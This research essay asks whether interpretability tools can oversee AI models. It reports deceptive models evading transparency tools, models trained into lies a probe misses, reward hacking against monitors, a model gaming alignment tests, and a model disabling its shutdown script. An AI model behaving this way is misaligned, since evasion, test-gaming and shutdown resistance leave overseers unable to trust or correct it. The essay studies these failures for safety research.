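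In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger imagines that an overseer's tools show that a model cares about gold coins, and developers add a penalty to the training loss whenever the tools detect this. The developers want the model to stop caring about coins, but it may still care in a way the tools don't detect. Hubinger calls tools "robust-to-training" if they keep giving correct answers when developers train on their output.

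Some invented numbers show how training could favour the cosmetic change over the real one. Suppose the penalty equals the tool's reading, and either change would lower it by 0.8, from 0.9 to 0.1. If caring about coins also helps the model with its training task, losing that concern might add 0.3 to the rest of the loss. The real change would then reduce the total loss by only 0.5, and the cosmetic one by 0.8. Training may still arrive at the real change if small adjustments to the weights lead there more easily.

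As a defence, Hubinger suggests understanding each change that training makes to the weights. An overseer could then tell whether a better reading reflects a real improvement or a flaw in the tool. In 2022 he described progress on such tools as essentially non-existent. *Transparency Trichotomy* suggests reducing the pressure by training only on measures fairly easy to satisfy, such as whether a model has some broad property.

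### A model that tries to appear safe

Xu thought inspection was "approximately as gameable as human judgment" because it requires so many judgement calls. A model that could predict what inspectors find reassuring might therefore exploit their mistakes, but it would also need some way to influence what they see inside it. Xu did not know how hard that would be.

Xu and Hubinger both expected a deceptive model to be better at defeating inspection than training would be. Training works through small, local steps that people may learn to follow, while a deceptive model could be at least as intelligent as a person. Hubinger acknowledged reasons to expect the opposite, since training has more direct access to the weights than the model does and usually uses far more computing power than running the model.

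### The 2019 exchange

In 2019, a critic argued that a deceptive model would adapt to transparency tools. The critic imagined a contest between a model and an equally intelligent overseer who cannot read the weights directly and relies on a tool to describe them. The tool must leave things out to keep its description short enough to understand. In the critic's example, a network that recognises cars also checks whether the light is dim. The model will be used at night, and the check is its signal to start misbehaving. The tool omits the check because it appears to be a minor feature that helps with night photographs, so the overseer, who is clever enough to see the danger, never learns about the check.

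The critic then argued that a model could exploit a weak tool, while a tool strong enough never to omit anything important could detect deception by itself, leaving the overseer with nothing to do. The critic therefore preferred to train a single deception checker end to end, but admitted that this is impossible if the overseer is human.

The dilemma is too strict, because a tool can measure one thing reliably without being enough for a verdict. A blood test may measure sugar accurately, but a doctor still makes the diagnosis and can use other tests too. The worry about omissions is stronger, since an overseer can't weigh evidence that no tool provides.

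Hubinger agreed that there is little hope of catching a model once it is fully deceptive and working out how to fool the tools. His plan was to use the tools during training to keep the model from reaching that stage. This relies on precursor checking, in which an overseer looks for precursors of deception, such as long-term planning, and corrects them. If the overseer succeeds, the tools need to work only on the models that arise during training, and never on a deceptive one. The model must also not become able to fool the overseer between checks.

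Another participant thought this could be much easier than detecting deception in arbitrary models, if deception develops gradually. A commenter asked what data could train the critic's deception checker, and why it would generalise to real models. The critic conceded that watching a model throughout training would probably make it much safer, but still thought an overseer could catch a finished deceptive model unless the model was much smarter.

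### Inspecting only the finished model

Hubinger's reply does not apply to an auditor who receives only a finished model. He said that someone who has to judge any model they are handed has "already lost". An auditor may find an honest mistake in such a model, but the reply gives no reason to trust a clean result if the model might be deceptive.

Checkpoints saved during training could partly solve this. Suppose a warning sign appears at step 41,000 and further training hides it by step 55,000. If developers save a copy every 10,000 steps, an auditor can find the sign in the copy from step 50,000. If they save one every 20,000 steps, the copies from steps 40,000 and 60,000 both look clean. Nobody knows how long a sign would stay visible in practice, or whether it would be visible at all. Olah's team was working on "model diffing", a way to compare models and identify which concepts differ.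 This could help an auditor follow the changes between copies.

Developers who inspect a model during training and use the results to correct it may be training it to pass. Discarding a model that fails and starting again, which Olah calls a mulligan, puts much less pressure on training to produce models that pass. Suppose half of all training runs produce a harmful model, and the tool catches 90% of the harmful models and passes every harmless one. Of 100 runs, 50 harmless models and 5 harmful ones pass, so a model that passes has a 9% chance of being harmful. That figure stays the same however many times the developers start again, as long as they don't change the training. But if 99 runs in 100 produce a harmful model, the chance rises to 91%. Penalising bad readings during training is riskier than starting again, because it may produce harmful models that the tool misses, and the tool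 may then catch fewer than 90% of them.

### Lie detectors in training

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) trained a probe to detect lies from a language model's activations, then used it to help label data for further training. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth earned 1, and a detected lie earned −1. Whether training produced honesty or evasion depended on how many lies the detector caught and on the training method.

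| How the model learned | Lies the detector caught in the labelled data | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| From scores for its own new answers | 95% | 8% |
| From scores for its own new answers | 57% | 93% |
| From fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

If a detector catches 57% of lies and misses the rest at random, a lie scores 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29 on average, much less than a truthful answer. The model must therefore have learned to tell lies that the detector was unusually likely to miss, and Cundy and Gleave found that such models got past the detector very often. Learning from fixed pairs may have been safer because the model can't try new answers and see how they score.

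A stronger penalty for moving away from the original, honest model also reduced lying. In some of the deceptive models, many lies still scored higher than honest answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms. The detector always read the original model's activations, so these results do not show whether it would stay accurate on the trained model's activations.

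### Probes on a model that is changing

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested probes on the model being trained. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, tasks with loopholes and penalised it when a monitor detected cheating. Some monitors were probes, and others were language models that read the answers. On coding tasks, the model learned to cheat in most runs with either kind of monitor.

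A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would hold up. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes, with accuracies of 70% and 90%, did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A model can learn from mistakes that follow a pattern, which random mistakes do not. An overseer therefore needs to know which cases a monitor gets wrong as well as how many.

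The probes lost accuracy partly because the model's internal representations changed. This is worrying because other inspection tools may rely on the same representations, and the model's answers may not reveal the change. The change also occurred in some runs where a more specialised probe had prevented cheating, so good behaviour during training is not evidence that the probe still works.

Discarding the answers a probe flagged, instead of penalising the model for them, avoided this change in representations, but some cheating continued. In two other settings, the researchers also used a more sensitive threshold and easier training tasks. In medical conversations, where the model could gain by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the combined method reduced such agreement to the level of a model trained without that incentive. It helped only slightly when the model could gain by inventing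 facts for biographies. The probe caught 68% of the inventions in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to cheat.

### Detectors that stayed accurate

Wehner and Fritz (2025) had more encouraging results in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They generated several answers to each of many toxic comments, used probes to choose the least and most toxic answers, and trained a small model to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, they trained a model on choices made by a classifier that read only the text. The table gives probe accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic answer above a random harmless one, and is 0.5 for a probe that guesses.

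| What chose the training answers | Toxic answers afterwards | AUC of probes kept out of training | AUC of probes trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Before training, 23% of answers were toxic. Training on the probes' choices therefore reduced toxicity, and left it easier to detect than training on the classifier's choices did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model kept the distinction the probes relied on because it needed that distinction to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Like the safer method in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, this method used answers generated before training.

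When Wehner and Fritz instead added a probe's score directly to the training loss, the probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but new probes trained afterwards regained the lost accuracy. They ran each experiment only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three answers. Toxicity is also easy to see in the text, unlike the motives an overseer would most want to detect.

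In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false statements. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so changes to the trained model's representations could not affect them directly. With monitoring probes running and the best of 32 attempted corrections chosen each time, the system made 58% fewer false statements than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model becoming less likely to make false statements initially. The rest came from the corrections and their effect on the text that followed. The result shows that probes can provide a useful reward, but it provides less evidence about whether they would stay accurate on the trained model.

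### When a probe seems to fail

A detector can fail on a model trained to deceive even if the model has not hidden the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained a model to play a game in which it should tell an ally a secret number, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards.

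With allies, the true number and the number the model should give are always the same, so the training data could not determine which one the probe would track. With rivals, the two are always opposites, so an AUC of 0.006 for the truth is an AUC of 0.994 for the number the model should give. Probes that Jayabahu trained on both kinds of conversation identified the truth perfectly, even though the model lied to rivals every time.

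These better probes also had about twice as many examples, and the number appeared in the prompt, so they may have read a stored copy of it. The training rewarded lying but did not penalise the model for what a probe detected. Even so, an overseer should check how a probe was trained before concluding that a model has learned to evade it. Retraining the probe doesn't always help. In one of Jayabahu's comparisons, an older probe and one retrained only on conversations with allies were both perfect with allies, but with rivals the older probe had an AUC of 0.986 and the retrained one had 0.080.

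### Keeping some tools out of training

Some AI safety researchers call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Goodfire nevertheless wants to use such tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data, an approach it calls intentional design. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on the technique because it might help with safety, but does not assume that developers should use it on the most advanced models. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that the main problem arises when developers train on all their reliable tools, leaving none to check the result.

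Keeping a tool out of training helps only if it does not share the weaknesses of the tools used in training. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes stayed accurate, but Wong and colleagues found that held-out language models became worse at judging answers. The judge used in training became 43% less accurate, and three held-out judges became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same runs. Those judges read text rather than a model's internals, so inspection tools may behave differently. An overseer could check whether held-out tools still work by testing them on the trained model with cases whose answers are already known, which is possible for a planted lie but much harder for a motive that nobody knows how to reveal.

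## Can inspection give a full understanding of a model?

An overseer who understood a whole model would not have to worry about what a tool had left out, or whether training had moved a bad motive to a place the tool does not cover. Some researchers have aimed for this from the start. Elhage and colleagues compared their work with turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hoped it might help people anticipate safety problems in models that nobody had built yet. But "full understanding" can mean at least three things, and they are not equally hard to achieve:

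- **Full description:** every part of the model has a correct description.
- **Full prediction:** together, the descriptions predict what the model will do on any input.
- **Full assurance:** the descriptions are enough to rule out a given behaviour, such as planting back doors in code.

### Correct descriptions that predict nothing

Suppose 100 neurons feed an output neuron, each with a weight of 1, and the output neuron activates when their total is above 12. Inspectors have correctly described each of the 100 as having an activation of 10 on its own subject and between 0 and 0.2 on everything else. If a text is about just one of these subjects, the matching neuron contributes 10 and the other 99 together add between 0 and 19.8. The total could be anywhere from 10 to 29.8, so the inspectors can't tell from their descriptions whether the output neuron will activate. More exact descriptions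 would let them predict this, but they would also be longer, and the most exact description of a neuron is its list of weights, which the inspectors already had.

Prediction gets harder still when a model acts over many steps. Each token a language model writes becomes part of its next input, and an agent also takes in whatever its tools return. If inspectors could predict each token correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, they would have a 37% chance of getting 1,000 tokens in a row right and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting 10,000 right. Many mistakes would be harmless, because an agent can word the same action in different ways. But a mistake about which file the agent deletes would spoil every later prediction.

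### Perfect predictions that guarantee nothing

An overseer can find out exactly what a model does on any single input by running it. This rules out very little about its behavior on other inputs, because there are too many to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A description of the model's internals improves on running the model only if it lets the overseer reason about a great many inputs at once.

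An overseer can sometimes easily be certain of how a model will behave in one respect without having a full description of it. For example, the toy stripe detector can never output a negative number, because its last step replaces negative numbers with zero. The overseer can be certain of this without knowing what either channel detects.

In other cases even clear code would not give a full understanding. Imagine that inspectors translate a coding assistant into readable code and find a rule telling it to write a back door if the input contains a prime factor of RSA-2048 that ends in 3. Anyone could predict what the assistant will do with a given input, but whether any input can trigger the rule depends on RSA-2048's two prime factors, which nobody has published. The overseer should reject the assistant anyway, because the rule itself is alarming. The decision would be much harder if the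 rule were scattered over thousands of lines that each looked harmless.

### A program as long as the Linux kernel

According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah thought in 2019 that researchers could fully understand a neural network by turning it into code that people can follow and that is faithful to the network. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel. His intuition was that networks learn meaningful features, so with enough effort people could inspect every neuron. He contrasted this approach with interpretability research that only approximates what a network does in particular cases. He recognised that few people in AI safety shared his belief that such full understanding was possible.

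The Linux kernel is a good, though perhaps discouraging, comparison for someone overseeing a model. It has tens of millions of lines of code, and no one person understands them all, but its maintainers divide up the work and keep it running. They also miss flaws, such as Dirty COW, which let ordinary users take control of a computer and stayed in the kernel for about nine years although anyone could read the code. A readable version of a model might likewise contain a dangerous flaw that no reader had noticed.

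Olah also had a theory of how interpretability changes as models improve. Very simple models, such as a linear regression with a few coefficients, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they can't express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. More capable models can express those concepts, so they are clearer, as InceptionV1 was compared with AlexNet, an earlier image classifier. Olah expected this trend to continue until about human level. He thought that beyond that level, models' concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien to people.

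The evidence on the middle part of this curve is mixed. Cammarata's larger networks had neurons for more specific things, as the theory predicts. But Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine image networks and found none that people could interpret more easily than InceptionV1. The decline in the last part matters most for oversight, because an alien concept may have no accurate description in ordinary words. Hubinger, who wrote the account, suspected that this decline only reflects the limits of a human overseer. If AI extended the overseer's abilities, he thought interpretability might keep rising or level off. But people would then have to trust the AI's understanding of concepts they did not share.

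### How long would it take to read every neuron?

Cammarata expects researchers to test explanations of neurons and circuits with experiments "at agentic scale", meaning that AI agents would do much of the work. He calls his retrained InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He also reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. If he is right that researchers can describe most neurons without untangling them first, they can estimate how much work a full description would take.

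Gemma 3 27B, an open language model, has about 1.33 million MLP neurons. Spending ten minutes on each would take 222,000 hours, or 123 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of an overview of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse-engineering networks. If they did nothing else, they would finish in 7 to 15 months. The table compares one person with 1,000 AI agents that work at the same speed but never stop.

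| Task | Items | One person | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe every neuron, at ten minutes each | 1.33 million | 123 years | 9 days |
| Describe both poles of every neuron, at ten minutes each | 2.67 million | 247 years | 19 days |
| Look at every pair of neurons, at one second each | 890 billion | 137,000 years | 28 years |

The first two rows suggest that a full description of the neurons is now feasible. It would be an enormous project for people, but agents could finish it in less than three weeks. The third row shows why such a description would still fall well short of full prediction. In a language model, almost any neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream. Most pairs won't matter, and software can discard many of them quickly, but circuits often involve more than two neurons. The table also leaves out the attention heads and everything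 that happens in the residual stream.

Ten minutes may be more than enough for a neuron that responds to Colorado but far too little for others. Cammarata estimated that 2% to 4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B are puzzling. At the same rate, between 53,000 and 107,000 of Gemma's poles would remain unexplained, and an overseer would have to assume that anything dangerous might be among them.

Someone also has to check the agents' work. A person could examine 1,000 randomly chosen descriptions in about 170 hours. If they found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the descriptions were wrong, which still allows for 4,000 wrong ones. This would be an excellent result for a scientist who wants to know how the model usually works, but it would not reassure someone looking for a single hidden trigger, especially if the agents that wrote the descriptions might have a reason to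 conceal it.

### How much does anyone understand now?

The alignment researcher Jacob Hilton estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work. Cammarata thinks that about 90% of one model's neuron poles have one main function. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. There is no agreed unit for how much of a model people understand.

The share of a model's behavior that a single explanation is said to capture can vary greatly with the choice of scale. Researchers can replace part of a model with their explanation of it and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, and the loss rises to 3 when the explanation replaces the part and to 10 when the part is deleted. The explanation avoids 7 of the 8 points of loss that deletion adds, so on this scale it captures 87.5% of what the part does.

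Bushnaq prefers to measure an explanation by the compute needed to train a model that predicts as badly as the one with the explanation in place, because the last improvements in loss take by far the most compute. Going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is a much bigger setback than going from 4.5 to 5.0. For simplicity, suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.25. The rise from 2 to 3 then undoes four such increases, so the model with the explanation in place is only as good as one trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute. On this scale, the same explanation captures 0.01%.

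The compute scale suits an overseer's question better, because the abilities that take the most compute to train are also the ones that distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Bushnaq's estimates were for one sparse autoencoder in one layer. He added that studying circuits requires inserting autoencoders in several layers at once, which may make the predictions even worse. Percentages like Hilton's are therefore more useful as a warning about how much remains to be explained than as a measure of progress from year to year.

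### Descriptions hold only where somebody has tested them

Researchers describe what a neuron responds to by generalising from the texts they happened to use. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott give an example in their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found a compelling pattern. When they searched a different set of sentences, the pattern disappeared and the neuron responded most strongly to another kind of sentence.

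Circuits can have the same problem. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying a group of components that seemed to carry out one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components did less well, so other parts of the model must also have been involved. The months of work also suggest that a few minutes per circuit would be far too little.

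testingthewaters argues that a theory is valuable for what it predicts in new situations, and proposes a simple standard: an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than the prompt does. By this standard, "this neuron responds to Colorado" adds little when the prompt is about Denver. It would add a great deal if it let someone predict a mistake on a prompt that never mentions the state. The post also points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether techniques developed on open models work on commercial models with unpublished designs.

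More data reduces this problem but can't remove it, because even the 10 billion tokens that Tigges and colleagues searched are unlikely to include an input designed to be unlike ordinary text.

### Do complex systems have short explanations?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is a mistake to aim for a full understanding of a model through inspection. Meteorologists forecast the weather and psychologists explain decisions by studying larger patterns rather than tracking every molecule or neuron, because a complex system has huge numbers of parts with countless weak interactions. People often cannot explain even their own choices. For example, a driver may pick one parking space over the next because of too many small factors to name.

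Their main argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind can't capture everything an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph were enough, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Any short explanation will therefore leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

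This argument is convincing against short explanations, but Olah never promised a short one. His program as long as the Linux kernel would be more than a million times longer than a paragraph. The argument also applies to longer explanations, but less strongly. At 20 words each, descriptions of all Gemma's neurons would come to about 27 million words, or 160 megabytes of text. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 54 gigabytes, more than 300 times as much, so the descriptions almost certainly omit a lot. How much they omit depends partly on the reader. The word "Colorado" takes eight bytes, but it conveys far more to someone who already knows about Denver, the Rockies and the state's politics. So an explanation can be much shorter than the model if the reader shares the model's concepts. This advantage would shrink if models moved on to the alien concepts Olah predicted.

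Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down. In representation engineering, the approach they favour, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. They note that models often behave much the same even after entire layers are removed, which suggests that the overall organisation matters more than individual parts. This is a sensible way to study how a model usually behaves, but a pattern averaged over many neurons could easily miss a rare trigger that depends on only a few.

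They also wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". That is no longer a fair summary, because Anthropic has used an inspection tool called a natural language autoencoder to trace a released model's odd language switches to particular training examples. The tool does not explain individual neurons or circuits, so the case fits their preference for larger patterns better than it fits Olah's programme.

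### Google DeepMind turns to practical problems

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues said they now preferred to work directly on safety problems, using whatever method solves them. They were disappointed by how little the more ambitious work, including their own, had achieved.

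Nanda and colleagues had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to make them reproduce activations more accurately. They later thought they had learned little from this, because nobody knew what a lower but still imperfect error meant. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from an autoencoder's readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They now begin with a "proxy task", a test on current models that should indicate progress on a larger goal. The auditing game is one such task.

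They listed several obstacles to full reverse-engineering:

- Networks may store features in superposition, including across several layers.
- Sparse autoencoders leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away.
- Models can compensate when researchers switch a part off.
- Models now rely more on long reasoning, repeated conversation and tools, so one pass through the network explains less of what they do.
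- Networks designed to be readable are too expensive to compete with the most advanced models.

The neuron research of autumn 2026 weakens the first two items. If researchers can read neurons directly, they may not need to undo superposition there or accept an autoencoder's errors. The other items remain, and agents that work for hours have made the fourth more serious.

Nanda and colleagues did not rule out that full reverse-engineering might work with more time and investment. They called it "one bet among several" and said it should be judged by what it achieves on practical tasks. Nanda is blunter in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, which quotes him as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he sees no realistic route to the robust guarantees some people want.

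A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps, so researchers who think small steps can succeed should usually prefer them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if interpretability methods must beat simpler methods on a chosen score, the research that survives will be whatever improved the score, even if it explained nothing.

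Both criticisms have some merit, but the decision depends heavily on how soon artificial general intelligence arrives. Nanda and colleagues gave substantial weight to it arriving within two to five years. If it does, a theory that takes 15 years to become useful will come too late to help with the first such systems. Otherwise, the shift may have kept the field from reaching some of its deepest results.

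### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic was the company most closely associated with the goal of fully understanding models. In 2025 Amodei wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers would understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable components and working out how they interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

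The DeepMind team stressed disappointing progress, whereas Lindsey begins by arguing that inspection is urgently needed. Overseers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch problems, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating these incidents often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its output may not show this.

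The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some longer-term basic research into how models think and generalise, including studying them at several levels of abstraction. The team therefore still aims to understand models, but it no longer treats a complete list of components as the main way to do so.

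The two companies' reasons conflict on one point. Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest method first, and they illustrate this with an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished working through maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing or shutting down took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations. That was a good reason not to inspect the model in 2025, but the same approach will probably solve fewer cases as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

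Some interest in the more ambitious programme remains. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire.

### What partial understanding can do

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example. On the company's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a pair of prompts to find a direction linked to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction from the activations during the tests, a technique called steering, the rate rose to about 8%.

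The team did this without knowing how the model recognises a test, using one pair of prompts and no sparse autoencoder. The 0% score was clearly misleading, and partial understanding was enough to show it. The 8% is less certain as an estimate of how the model would behave in real use. Several other steering directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone, so the result depends on which direction researchers choose. Steering can also have side effects, which may have caused some of the bad behaviour.

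Comparing two versions of a model can also teach us something useful without fully explaining either one. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model that had been given extra training with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had hidden, including back doors. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of these methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a developer who relied on a lower test score would have believed it was gone.

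Finding knowledge that is still there requires only best-case transparency, whereas certifying that none remains would require worst-case transparency.

Partial understanding can also support monitoring. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. He does not expect any one method to establish that a model is safe, and wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. A portfolio helps more when its methods fail in different cases. Suppose three checks each miss 30% of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, only 2.7% of dangerous models will get past all three. If they all miss the same models, the figure stays at 30%. Three probes trained on the same examples would probably miss nearly the same models. An overseer would do better to combine a probe with behavioural tests and a neuron-by-neuron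 comparison with an earlier version of the model, because these methods are less likely to miss the same models.
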